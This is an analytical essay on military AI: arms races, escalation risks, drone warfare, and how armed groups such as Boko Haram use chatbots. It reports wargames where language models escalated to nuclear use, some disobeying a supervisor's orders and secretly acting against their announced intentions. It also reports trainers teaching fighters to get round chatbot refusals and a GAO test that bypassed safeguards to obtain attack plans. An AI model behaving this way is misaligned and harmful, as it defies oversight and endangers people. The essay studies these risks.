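Scharre accepts that military AI could lead to an arms race in the broader sense that biologists use, in which predators and prey keep adapting to each other. A hunter gets faster, for example, and its prey gets better at hiding. In the military case, countries would automate more and more to keep up with one another's speed. Jamming and autonomous navigation in Ukraine already fit the biological description fairly well, regardless of either side's total spending.

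Taking Wallace's stricter test one part at a time gives the following results:

| Part of the test | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Comparable rivals with closely linked policies | Met by the United States and China; doubtful for the United States and Russia |
| American military spending growing by more than 10% | Requested, but not approved |
| Chinese military spending growing by more than 10% | Not met on published figures, which show about 7% |
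| Russian military spending growing by more than 10% | Met in 2024, because of the war in Ukraine |
| Abnormal growth in comparable rivals at the same time | Not met |
| Rivalry as the cause | Partly met; nobody can measure how much of the growth it explains |
| Abnormal growth in spending on autonomous weapons alone | Requested in the United States; cannot be measured in China or Russia |

Scharre's conclusion therefore still holds in the strict sense, though by a smaller margin than in 2021. It could stop holding within a year or two if a large reconciliation bill passes and Chinese spending then rises faster.

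The test has a serious weakness when applied to autonomous weapons, because they can be very cheap. At the Hornet's reported price of $6,000, a million drones would cost $6 billion, less than 0.6% of the current American defence budget. The United States and China could each buy a million such weapons in a year, purely out of fear of each other, and their total military spending might still grow at a rate Wallace considered normal. The test was designed for battleships and nuclear missiles, and it would miss the kind of race that the 2015 signatories feared.

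The evidence for premise 2 is mixed. Several major powers are developing these weapons, and each cites the others as a reason to go faster. There is much less evidence for the signatories' stronger claim that one power's decision to develop them makes a race "virtually inevitable", because the United States is also buying them in response to Ukraine's experience and for reasons of industrial policy. This is a problem for advocates of a ban, since a treaty with China would remove only one of the Pentagon's reasons to buy.

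## Whether racing makes war more likely or harder to control

Premise 3 is that racing makes war more likely or harder to control. This could be true even if the present competition is not an arms race in Wallace's sense. The premise matters because wasted money alone would be a poor reason to give up a useful weapon. Many governments believe instead that well-armed rivals do not attack each other because neither expects to win. Advocates of restraint therefore have to explain how a race in autonomous weapons would start a war or stop leaders from ending one.

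### Fighting at machine speed

In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its rivals' machines made decisions faster, "even if they're bad". The security dilemma gives each side a reason to automate, because the one that waits for an officer's approval may lose the first exchange. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre describes how this process could lead to forces acting faster than leaders can direct them. A president who wanted to limit the fighting would be reacting to a situation that had already changed. CNAS (2021) warns that wars could also become harder to end.

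Some Chinese scholars call this point a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call it "hyperwar". CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* uses another term, "flash wars", by analogy with stock market flash crashes. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, as trading programs reacted to the market and to one another. An automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped stop the fall. Exchanges now have circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price moves too quickly.

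A financial regulator can force every trader to stop at the same moment, but nobody has that power over the United States and China. They would have to agree on a pause in advance, and each would worry that the other would use it to move more weapons into position. Armies also can't undo an attack the way exchanges can cancel trades made during a crash.

Drone warfare also differs from automated trading in a more reassuring way. A program can sell shares many times a second, but an attack drone has to fly to its target and is destroyed when it gets there. A clash between two drone forces might use up the drones within range before it became a general war, and somebody would then have to order more in. The danger is greatest where two rivals keep large numbers of armed machines close together.

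Nobody has yet documented a war that began or grew because autonomous weapons reacted to each other. Scharre also points out that armed forces have a strong interest in controlling their own weapons. That interest may weaken once officers believe that waiting for approval means losing. The speed argument is therefore plausible, but it rests on reasoning and an analogy.

### AI systems that recommend targets

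Software can speed up a war even if humans operate every weapon. The American Maven Smart System combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications. It helps officers find targets, choose how to attack them and assess the damage, and can then produce a new list of targets. *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition*, by Nimra Javed for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, describes the system's use in the 2026 war against Iran. American forces struck 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of that war, according to the White House.

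That is one target about every four minutes, day and night. Many officers were working at once, so we can't infer from this figure how long anyone spent checking each target. But *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the danger that people who come to depend on a machine's advice may carry it out with so little thought that the machine is effectively in charge.

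Javed expects these systems to encourage arms competition. A longer list of targets is of little use without missiles to hit them, and faster strikes empty stockpiles sooner. After the Iran war, the US Navy asked for a 1,200% increase in Tomahawk missile production. Javed concedes there is no evidence that the targeting software caused this demand, and a large air campaign would have used up missiles anyway.

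Javed's argument about nuclear weapons is more worrying. A country with a small arsenal protects it partly by hiding it, for example on mobile launchers. If a rival's software might find the launchers, the country no longer knows how many it needs. It may build more, or plan to fire its missiles earlier in a crisis. A promise not to use targeting software against nuclear forces would help only if others could check it, which she admits would be difficult.

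### Rushed testing

Scharre uses the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, as a warning about AI. The aircraft's developers planned 103 tests of vortex ring state, in which a rotor loses lift as the aircraft descends through its own disturbed air, but ran only 33 because of schedule pressure. In April 2000 a V-22 entered this state and crashed, killing 19 service members. Scharre writes that four crashes during development killed 30 people in all. The programme's manager later admitted that a funding deadline had mattered more than complete testing.

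AI makes this problem worse because a system that learns from data can fail in ways its designers did not anticipate. A 2019 RAND assessment for Congress found the Pentagon's testing "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". Earlier that year, Scharre argued in *Killer Apps* (Foreign Affairs) that the belief in a race was more dangerous than falling behind, because it would push every country to deploy unsafe systems.

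Recent decisions in the United States and Russia show that officials are willing to accept less testing. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing to cut its staff to 46 people, about half the previous number. His January 2026 strategy treated testing requirements as possible obstacles to speed. Russia launched V2U drones at the front while it was still training their software. This evidence does not include a case of an autonomous weapon failing because a test was skipped.

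It is also unclear how much of the hurry comes from racing. No rival was about to field its own V-22, and the deadline that mattered came from the budget. Russia was at war and would have wanted its drones quickly with or without an American programme. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, think even smaller wars could push armed forces to deploy AI too early. They expect the pressure to depend on how much speed and performance an army must give up to make its systems safe. Commanders have their own reason to test a weapon that would be useless if it were unreliable.

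Accidents do not necessarily lead to war. The V-22's crashes killed Americans, which gave no other country a reason to fight. Iran did not widen the conflict after the USS *Vincennes* shot down its airliner, killing 290 people. A faulty drone that crossed a border during a tense week could have worse results, but governments can recognise a mistake and decide not to retaliate if they have time to find out what happened. Rushed testing is therefore most dangerous when events move too fast for them to do so.

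### Using force when no soldiers are at risk

Simpson and Müller did not answer the objection that leaders who risk none of their own soldiers may use force more often. Some of those attacks could lead to wars. Research on piloted drones supports part of this objection. In survey experiments with Americans, described in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), James Walsh and Marcus Schulzke found that drones affected support for military action, but that the effect depended on the circumstances. Such surveys measure what people say about an imaginary mission, and a president with real intelligence reports and allies may decide differently.

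Drones can also make it easier to back down. Erik Lin-Greenberg, in *Wargame of Drones* (2022), had national-security professionals play through a crisis in which the enemy shot down one of their aircraft. They responded with more restraint when the aircraft was a drone than when it had a crew. Similarly, after Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike that might have killed 150 people, calling it "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone".

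The overall effect therefore depends on how much drones change the number of armed incidents and the chance that each one leads to war. If drones double the number of incidents but halve that chance, the risk of war stays the same. Nobody has measured both well enough to say which effect is larger.

This is also a weak argument for banning autonomy in particular, because remotely piloted drones already keep their pilots out of the target's reach. Autonomy would matter more if it let a government fight a large war with very few people.

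### Misjudged signals

States in a crisis try to frighten each other without starting a war, and each has to guess what the other means. NDU Press (2023) distinguishes accidental escalation, which results from events nobody intended, from inadvertent escalation, in which a state does what it meant to do but the other side finds it more threatening than expected. A drone attacking the wrong ship because of a software fault would be accidental escalation, while putting a fleet of drones into automatic mode as a precaution could cause inadvertent escalation.

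*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND wargame in which players commanded forces with many autonomous systems in a future confrontation in Asia. Players changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to show resolve, much as a government today might put its bombers on alert, but the speed of the systems led to unintended escalation. The researchers also concluded that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, presumably because a state that puts its own people in danger has more to lose by backing down.

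Autonomy settings are a poor way to send a message because the other side cannot see them. Satellites can photograph bombers on a runway but cannot detect a change in a drone's software. A Sasakawa Peace Foundation article that discusses the wargame adds that machines will have to deter both people and other machines. A threat that would frighten a general has no effect on a drone unless its programmers anticipated the threat.

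One wargame cannot show how often any of this would happen. The players knew that nobody would die, and another group might have been more cautious. Wong and colleagues recommended playing more scenarios.

### Language models in charge of nuclear weapons

Researchers have also had large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the role of national leaders. These models do not steer drones, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But in May 2026 the Pentagon agreed with seven companies to deploy their AI systems on classified networks, so models could well influence the advice leaders receive.

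Rivera and colleagues ran an early experiment in which eight copies of one language model governed eight invented countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. They ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios. All five escalated at first, even when the game began without a conflict, and they kept increasing their military strength although they could have disarmed. The publicly available models rarely or never chose nuclear attacks. GPT-4-Base, a version without the usual safety training, chose them for about 7% of its actions.

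All five of those models are now obsolete, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 newer models that had similar results. Better reasoning did not remove the problem, and some models disobeyed their supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used a more elaborate game, in which two models led rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, with 329 turns in all.

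At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. When one side threatened or carried out a nuclear attack, the other reduced its level of violence only 25% of the time. GPT-5.2 was cautious and won none of its games without a deadline, but it was far more aggressive in games with one and won 75% of them. A system that seems restrained in an ordinary test could therefore behave very differently in a crisis.

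Payne also included accidents. Nuclear-level actions had a 5–15% chance of becoming one to three steps more extreme, and only the side responsible knew that this was unintended. Three choices ended at the highest level, full strategic nuclear war, but in two of them GPT-5.2 had picked a lower step and an accident raised it to that level. This illustrates how a rival could mistake an accident for a decision. Payne set the odds, so the results are not evidence of how often accidents happen.

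The rules also rewarded aggression. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions, and a side that gained enough territory won the game. A concession would usually have lost a model territory, so it is less surprising that no model made one.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used no such scoring. They gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, with real countries in the leading role, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8% and 23% of the time. No model chose actual use in more than 1.9% of its answers. These figures are not directly comparable with Payne's, because a long game gives a model many chances to use a weapon, but they suggest that the game itself accounts for much of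 his 95%.

The models' answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, with the options in different orders, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. Some models also recommend nuclear strikes far less often when they reason in Japanese, according to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which notes that Payne ran all his games in English.

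In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) object to using such games to predict how people will behave. A wargame is useful because human players bring their experience, fears and professional habits to it. Language models learn from published writing, which contains much more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. The simulations are therefore a good reason to keep these models away from crisis decisions, but they provide very little evidence that autonomous drones would make the United States and China more likely to fight.

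### What followed earlier arms races

Historical records come from real disputes rather than artificial games, but they don't cover autonomous weapons. Wallace's 1979 article covered 99 serious disputes between major powers. He identified arms races by multiplying the two sides' recent rates of military growth, which gives a high result when both are arming fast. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with three of the other 71.

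Paul Diehl could not reproduce Wallace's measure, and when he recounted in 1983 with his own, this large difference nearly disappeared. Wallace had multiplied the two sides' growth rates, which can mistake one country's build-up for a race. For example, growth of 30% on one side and 4% on the other gives 120, almost the same as 11% on both sides, which gives 121. He had also split the world wars into many pairs of countries and counted each pair separately, so most of his evidence came from a few enormous wars.

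In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Susan Sample tried to settle the argument by testing different measures of arms races on different lists of disputes. She found a positive and statistically significant link between arms races and escalation with every combination she used, and removing the doubtful cases from the world wars made little difference. The last row below shows one of her tests.

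| Analysis | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, 1983 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, 1997 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

If arms races had made no difference, about six of the 53 disputes in Sample's test would have become wars, but 14 did. Diehl found three wars after arms races where the same calculation gives about two, and these numbers are too small to support as confident a conclusion.

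A link between arms races and war does not prove that one causes the other. Two countries that hate each other may buy weapons because they expect to fight, and then fight for the reasons they already had. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to Sample that researchers still had to find out whether the connection was direct, indirect or spurious. If it is spurious, a treaty that stopped the arming would not change the risk of war.

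Gibler, Rider and Hutchison addressed this problem in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005) by looking only at countries that were already rivals. Rivals in arms races were still more likely than other rivals to get into disputes and wars. This makes it less likely that rivalry alone explains the link, but the link could still arise because some rivalries are more bitter than others, or because a government arms faster when it has secret reasons to expect an attack.

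The evidence therefore moderately supports premise 3. Arms races are a warning sign of war and may add to the danger, but in Sample's test almost three quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race did not become wars. The studies also measure arms races by troop numbers and spending, so they may miss a race in cheap drones.

### Whether drones favour the attacker or the defender

Jervis argued that the security dilemma is most dangerous when attacking is easier than defending. If whoever moves first is likely to win, even a peaceful state has reason to strike before its rival does. Both states can wait if defence is easier. Kempkey and colleagues likewise think that the effect of military AI competition on the risk of a great-power war depends partly on whether the technology favours attack or defence.

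At the front in Ukraine, cheap drones have mostly helped the defender. Both armies use them to watch the ground for kilometres on either side of the line, so an army can no longer gather tanks for a breakthrough without being seen and attacked. Since early 2024, Russia's main offensives have often advanced an average of only tens of metres a day. Mines, artillery and a shortage of soldiers also slow attackers, and Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive stalled when drones were less common. Still, a would-be invader who studied this war would have good reason to hesitate.

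Drones look much more useful to an attacker when the targets are far behind the front. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in trucks and used them against bombers at several air bases, including one in Siberia. Later that month, Israel opened its war against Iran partly by hitting air defences and missile launchers with drones its agents had hidden inside the country. Both attacks depended on surprise. Bombers on a runway and launchers in a known place are easy targets on the first day of a war, but they are much harder to hit once the enemy has moved or hidden them.

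Autonomy could strengthen the defender at the front by keeping drones useful under heavy jamming. It could also let a country attack hundreds of bases at once without hundreds of pilots. The second use is more dangerous in a crisis because each side would fear losing its bombers or missile launchers before it could use them.

A weakness of the Red Cross proposal is that it would restrict but not ban autonomous weapons that target bombers, radars and missile launchers. A ban on anti-personnel drones could save many lives and still leave states with the weapons that give them the most reason to strike first.

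## What armed groups have acquired, and how

Premise 4 of the case for a ban is that autonomous weapons will spread beyond the states that first build them. Reports about terrorists and AI often fail to distinguish between armed drones that people fly, chatbots that give fighters advice, and weapons that choose their own targets. The premise is only about the last of these, but a group that already has drones and a source of technical advice has less to learn before it can use such weapons.

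### Drones that people fly

Islamic State was the first armed group to use armed drones in large numbers, during the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2016 and 2017. Its fighters dropped grenades onto Iraqi troops from hobby quadcopters, each of which needed a pilot. General Raymond Thomas, who then commanded American special operations forces, said that 70 drones in the air within 24 hours had once nearly halted the Iraqi advance.

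The Houthis, who control northern Yemen, have much better drones because Iran has supplied them with designs, parts and training. In July 2024 one of their drones killed a man in Tel Aviv, more than 1,500 kilometres away. Such drones usually fly to coordinates entered before launch, so they are no more autonomous than a standard Shahed.

In the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, the al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM began dropping explosives from small drones in 2023. Jihadists in Nigeria have done the same. ActsSocial's *Digital Shadows* describes how Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) sent four drones carrying grenades in an attempted attack on a military base in Borno, in the north-east. ISWAP had previously used drones only to watch its enemies.

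The clearest figures on growth come from Mexico. According to Kempkey and colleagues, drug cartels there carried out five drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022, and 260 in the first six months of 2023. If attacks continued at that rate, the yearly total more than doubled again in 2023. These are counts of attacks, not of drones or deaths. Soldiers and journalists may have become better at reporting attacks, but that is unlikely to explain a rise this steep.

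Worldwide totals are harder to interpret. ACLED, which records political violence around the world, has counted 469 armed groups that have used drones. Its database includes armies and police forces among its armed actors, so the number of non-state groups could be considerably lower. The total also gives a militia that used one drone once the same weight as the Houthis. It is good evidence that drones are now common in small wars, but weak evidence of how much harm they do.

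### Boko Haram's AI units

Boko Haram is a jihadist movement in north-eastern Nigeria that has fought the government since 2009. It has split into two rival factions, JAS and the Islamic State-aligned ISWAP. In July 2026 Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, published a study of how both factions use AI. She based it on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*.

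The former members said the factions used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Lower-ranking fighters generally had no access, so they passed questions to a commander or to a dedicated AI unit, whose members consulted the chatbots and sent back advice. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts these units at five to 20 people. The units also managed accounts, paid for subscriptions and trained commanders, so that the factions would not lose the skill if one expert died.

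Foreign jihadists provided much of the training. Former ISWAP members described repeated visits between 2023 and 2025, including one session for about 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. The trainers brought laptops and taught commanders how to phrase questions and get round refusals. JAS received similar training through other contacts.

Many of the questions were about ordinary military problems, such as how to identify and repair captured weapons. In eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, a former ISWAP member recalls that the group saw motorcycles jump over bridges in a film, then used AI to learn how to jump the trenches around army positions. Another man says the group once sent 200 fighters into an attack and lost 60, and later learned from AI that it sometimes made sense to send only 20.

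Some uses were clearly ones that safeguards are meant to prevent. Former members reported that AI had helped them make more powerful explosives, and a few told Juelich they had used it to build better armed drones. These uses are still far from developing software that chooses a target.

### How far to trust the interviews

Accounts of the study differ on when the interviews took place. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) dates them to summer 2025 and early 2026. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) also gives 2025 and 2026, but France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) puts the most recent interviews in mid-2025. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates most of the interviews to 2023 and 2024.

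Juelich's own dates for her interviews are probably right. The earliest dates given for them probably belong to the events the interviewees described. According to eNCA, the study covers AI use in 2023 and 2024, and only one former member could speak about 2025, so the evidence is about chatbots that are now well out of date. Companies have since strengthened their safeguards, but newer models also draw on more information and give better technical advice.

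Former fighters may misremember, exaggerate what AI did to make a better story, or credit it with ideas that came from an experienced commander. Their chat logs would be much stronger evidence. But Juelich has worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, and she spoke to each person about twice on average, which gave her some chance to notice contradictions. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to find. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, considers such testimony imperfect by itself but potentially very valuable alongside other intelligence.

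It is also unclear how much the advice helped. Juelich did not measure this, and HSToday notes that she does not claim AI made possible any attack that the group could not otherwise have carried out. An army that loses 60 of 200 men might well try smaller units without a chatbot's advice. A passage that ASIS International quotes from the study makes a stronger claim, though even there AI is only part of the reason. It says that several improvements together, including better recruitment and easier procurement of drone parts, made coordinated drone attacks on several sites possible.

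Before the study, specialists mostly thought that jihadists used AI for propaganda and were not very good at it. GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, described African terrorist groups' use of AI as emerging, "with little sophistication". In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke criticise the tendency to portray violent extremists as "swift and skilled adopters" of new technology.

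The interviews contradict this view on speed and organisation, but less on sophistication. Boko Haram built training courses and specialist units around fairly simple questions. That fits the forecast in CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Terrorists' use of AI also isn't confined to Nigeria. Broekaert, the sceptic, helped document a significant increase in 2025 in terrorist plots involving commercial AI tools.

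### Chatbots under test

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested whether an attacker could get useful plans from the most popular chatbots. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 18 November 2026, describes what happened when investigators prompted ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned each chatbot to one of two scenarios, a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid.

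All four chatbots' safeguards reacted at some point, for example by refusing to answer or suspending the account. The investigators got past them with common techniques, and each chatbot produced a detailed attack plan in less than 12 hours. The investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged them feasible. None of the information was new, but GAO was worried that the chatbots had assembled in hours what might otherwise have taken weeks or months.

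According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), the investigators tested each chatbot only once. The safeguards failed on all four, but a single test of each cannot show how often they fail. The four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. One of the plans called for a drone, but the test covered attack planning, not how to make a drone autonomous.

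The GAO investigators only had to get answers from chatbots, not buy materials, build anything or hide from the police. Boko Haram had to do all of this during a war, which makes the successes reported by Juelich's interviewees more worrying than a good plan from a chatbot. However, GAO could verify its chatbot outputs, whereas Juelich had to rely on what people remembered.

People in Houthi-held Yemen tried to develop advanced missiles with the help of Claude, according to SecurityWeek's *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026). They tested a guided rocket, but the test failed and they never fielded a working device. Their location does not prove that they worked for the Houthis. Anthropic's own account of Claude misuse, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so it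 can't show how many users escaped notice.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

None of these drones or chatbots gave an armed group a weapon that selected its own target. JISS (2025), an Israeli think tank, described Islamic State's use of bombing drones as something that had already happened, but treated swarms and AI-enabled targeting by terrorists as a growing future risk. The suspected autonomous attacks in Libya and Ukraine all involved forces fighting for governments.

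An armed group could still have used such a weapon without anyone noticing. As in Libya, confirming it would require the drone's computer, which investigators are much less likely to recover after an attack on a remote army post in Mali than after a strike on a Ukrainian city.

Most groups also have little reason to want autonomy yet. Russell's argument that human pilots are more effective for a group with only a few drones seems to fit the record so far. Heavy jamming would change this, and armies that fight insurgents may well buy more jammers as drone attacks increase. But insurgents could turn to fibre-optic drones before autonomous targeting, as Russia and Ukraine did when they had trouble with machine vision.

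### How the weapons and skills travel

The computer is probably the easiest part of an autonomous weapon to obtain. A buyer can get a module like the one from the Zaporizhzhia strike without dealing with an arms trafficker.

Software that recognises people and vehicles is also freely available. CSIS expects terrorist groups to depend overwhelmingly on commercial models and open-source tools instead of developing advanced systems. But turning recognition software into a reliable weapon takes training footage and engineers. Few armed groups have anything like the footage that SkyFall used to train its interceptor, or the engineers to use it, although a group that did not care whom it killed would need much less.

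A sponsoring state could spare a group most of this work by handing over finished weapons. Iran's support for the Houthis is the obvious precedent. Kempkey and colleagues describe a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange military knowledge, so a design Russia tested in Ukraine might reach Yemen through Iran. But sponsors may hesitate for fear that investigators will trace the weapon back to them, or that the group will use it in an attack that provokes a war.

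Groups can also capture weapons or buy stolen ones. JISS cites reports that some groups are getting military-grade drones from smugglers, and notes that al-Qaeda and the Taliban made bombs from unexploded munitions. A group can use a captured autonomous drone at once if it still works. Copying the drone is harder because the group needs the software as well as the airframe. Encryption can stop the group from copying the software, but Russia does not always use it, as with the module from Zaporizhzhia. Chatbots may also help groups use captured weapons, since Boko Haram's fighters used them to identify unfamiliar weapons and learn how to maintain them.

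People also carry skills from one war to another. Kempkey and colleagues emphasise knowledge that is hard to find online, such as how to use a weapon under real conditions, evade countermeasures and fit new equipment into existing tactics. They cite reports that people linked to drug cartels joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly drones. This cannot explain how the rise in Mexico began. Cartel attacks had already increased from five to 107 by the end of 2021, and Ukraine created the legion after the full-scale Russian invasion in February 2022.

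Kempkey and colleagues conclude from the Mexican case that what has spread from conflict zones so far is "human skill, not AI knowledge". The Boko Haram study suggests that this is too broad. Islamic State's trainers taught ISWAP how to use AI, and Juelich thinks such knowledge now travels by the routes that have long carried weapons skills and battlefield tactics. But the trainers taught commanders to get answers from chatbots, not to program weapons, so the conclusion of Kempkey and colleagues still fits the evidence on autonomous targeting.

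### The Kalashnikov prediction so far

Drones with human pilots have come much closer to the 2015 letter's Kalashnikov prediction than autonomous weapons have:

| Part of the prediction | Armed drones with a pilot | Weapons that choose their own targets |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap, with no rare materials | Yes | Yes, for the parts of a small drone |
| Major military powers mass-produce them | Yes | Russia has probably begun |
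| They reach terrorists and warlords | Yes, in the Middle East, Africa and Mexico | No example among the groups above |
| They arrive through the black market | Partly; many come from ordinary shops | Too early to tell |

The spread of piloted drones supports the signatories' view that armed groups will quickly adopt a cheap and useful weapon, but it gives less support to their account of how this happens. They expected armies to order the weapons in bulk and armed groups to get them on the black market. Islamic State instead used drones that companies had designed for photographers and hobbyists. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not have stopped their sale, though controls on parts might have made them harder to get. The Houthis fit the signatories' account better because they depend on Iran, which builds drones for its own forces, although Iran supplies the group deliberately.

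The numbers are also much smaller than the comparison with Kalashnikovs implies. Mexican cartels carried out about ten drone attacks a week in the first half of 2023. Beskrestnov estimates that Russia was launching more V2Us than that each day in 2025. Neither the cartels nor Boko Haram has shown that it could make or buy autonomous drones by the thousand, the scale that Russell fears.

This is still weak evidence against the prediction. The Soviet army adopted the Kalashnikov in 1949, but the rifle did not become common among insurgents until the 1960s. States have used small autonomous drones in war for only a few years, and the signatories gave no date by which armed groups would have them. Premise 4 is well supported for piloted drones and plausible but unproven for autonomous weapons. The Houthis are a more likely early user than Boko Haram or the cartels, since they have experience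 with long-range drones and a sponsor that can mass-produce them.

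## Whether an armed group could kill on a mass scale with autonomous weapons

Premise 5 is that armed groups could do grave harm with autonomous weapons, beyond what they can already do by other means. The best-known argument about this started with the Future of Life Institute's short film *Slaughterbots* (2017), which came out during UN talks on autonomous weapons. In the film, armies build tiny drones that fly up to a person's head and set off an explosive charge. Terrorists get hold of them, and mass killings follow around the world. According to *Drone Swarms*, a US government publication, the film had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018.

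### The exchange over the film

Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's 2012 directive, answered in December with *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He agreed that such a world would be terrible but called the film "very much science fiction". Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* quotes the four assumptions he thought it relied on:

- Governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones to use as weapons of mass destruction.
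- No effective defence against them exists.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks.

Stuart Russell and three colleagues from the Future of Life Institute replied in *Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (Russell, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark, 2018) that factories were already mass-producing small lethal drones such as the Switchblade. Each drone still needed an operator. Once software removed that limit, the four expected production to rise dramatically and an arms race to make the drones smaller and cheaper.

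Scharre wrote that every military technology has a countermeasure and that something as simple as chicken wire could stop the film's drones. Russell and his co-authors responded by citing the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities in 1940 and 1941. Britain had every reason to find a defence, yet after 40,000 bomber sorties its countermeasures were at most 1.5% effective, less than at the start.

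The two sides were closer on which weapons terrorists could get. Scharre thought nothing could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, but he trusted governments to guard the military versions. Russell and his co-authors replied that mass-produced drones would probably be cheaper than AK-47s. They estimated Islamic State's 2015 budget at $2 billion, which would probably buy millions of drones if the black market sold them. But they assumed the drones would reach the black market, which was much of what they needed to prove.

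The case that armed groups could launch large coordinated attacks relied on Russell's scalability argument. A state can already send thousands of tanks or tens of thousands of soldiers, but an armed group can reach that scale only with autonomous weapons.

In his final comment, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre wrote that people can agree about what is technically feasible and still disagree about what will happen, because outcomes depend as much on politics and institutions as on engineering. Armed groups had recently sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria and three remote-controlled boats against a Saudi-flagged oil tanker. Scharre expected larger attacks with more autonomy, and eventually swarms. But he thought armed groups were unlikely to get enough drones, or good enough ones, for "weapons of mass destruction" to be a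 reasonable description.

### Mass production

Governments now make small lethal drones in large numbers. In April 2025 President Putin said Russia had produced 1.5 million drones in the past year, according to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, and Ukraine makes them on a similar scale. Most of these are bigger than the drones in the film, and most have a remote pilot.

Scharre was right about governments' intentions, since both armies wanted these drones for fighting each other, not as weapons of mass destruction. But Russell and his co-authors argued that a drone built to kill soldiers can also kill civilians, whatever governments intended. Some Russian pilots have used theirs to kill civilians. Of what Russell's group forecast, only the switch from pilots to software on the same scale has not yet happened.

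### Defences and what they cost

Jamming has been one of the most useful defences against small drones, but autonomy weakens it more than any other defence. Ukrainian attack drones missed far less often once they had autonomous navigation, though jamming did not cause all of the earlier misses. A city that relied on jammers would be badly prepared for drones that need no radio link.

The other defences in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Moving Targets* are physical barriers, shooting drones down and intercepting them with other drones. These can work whether or not a drone has a pilot. Ukraine has since hung nets over many roads near the front, which suggests that the proposal to use chicken wire was sound. Nets can protect a road or a doorway, but not a whole city.

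Attacking with drones has often cost less than defending against them. American warships in the Red Sea fired missiles costing around $2 million each at Houthi drones worth a small fraction of that. Ukraine has improved the ratio with interceptors that cost a few thousand dollars or less, while a Shahed costs tens of thousands. However, each of these interceptors chases a single large drone, and nobody has publicly shown that a city could afford to stop a thousand small drones arriving together.

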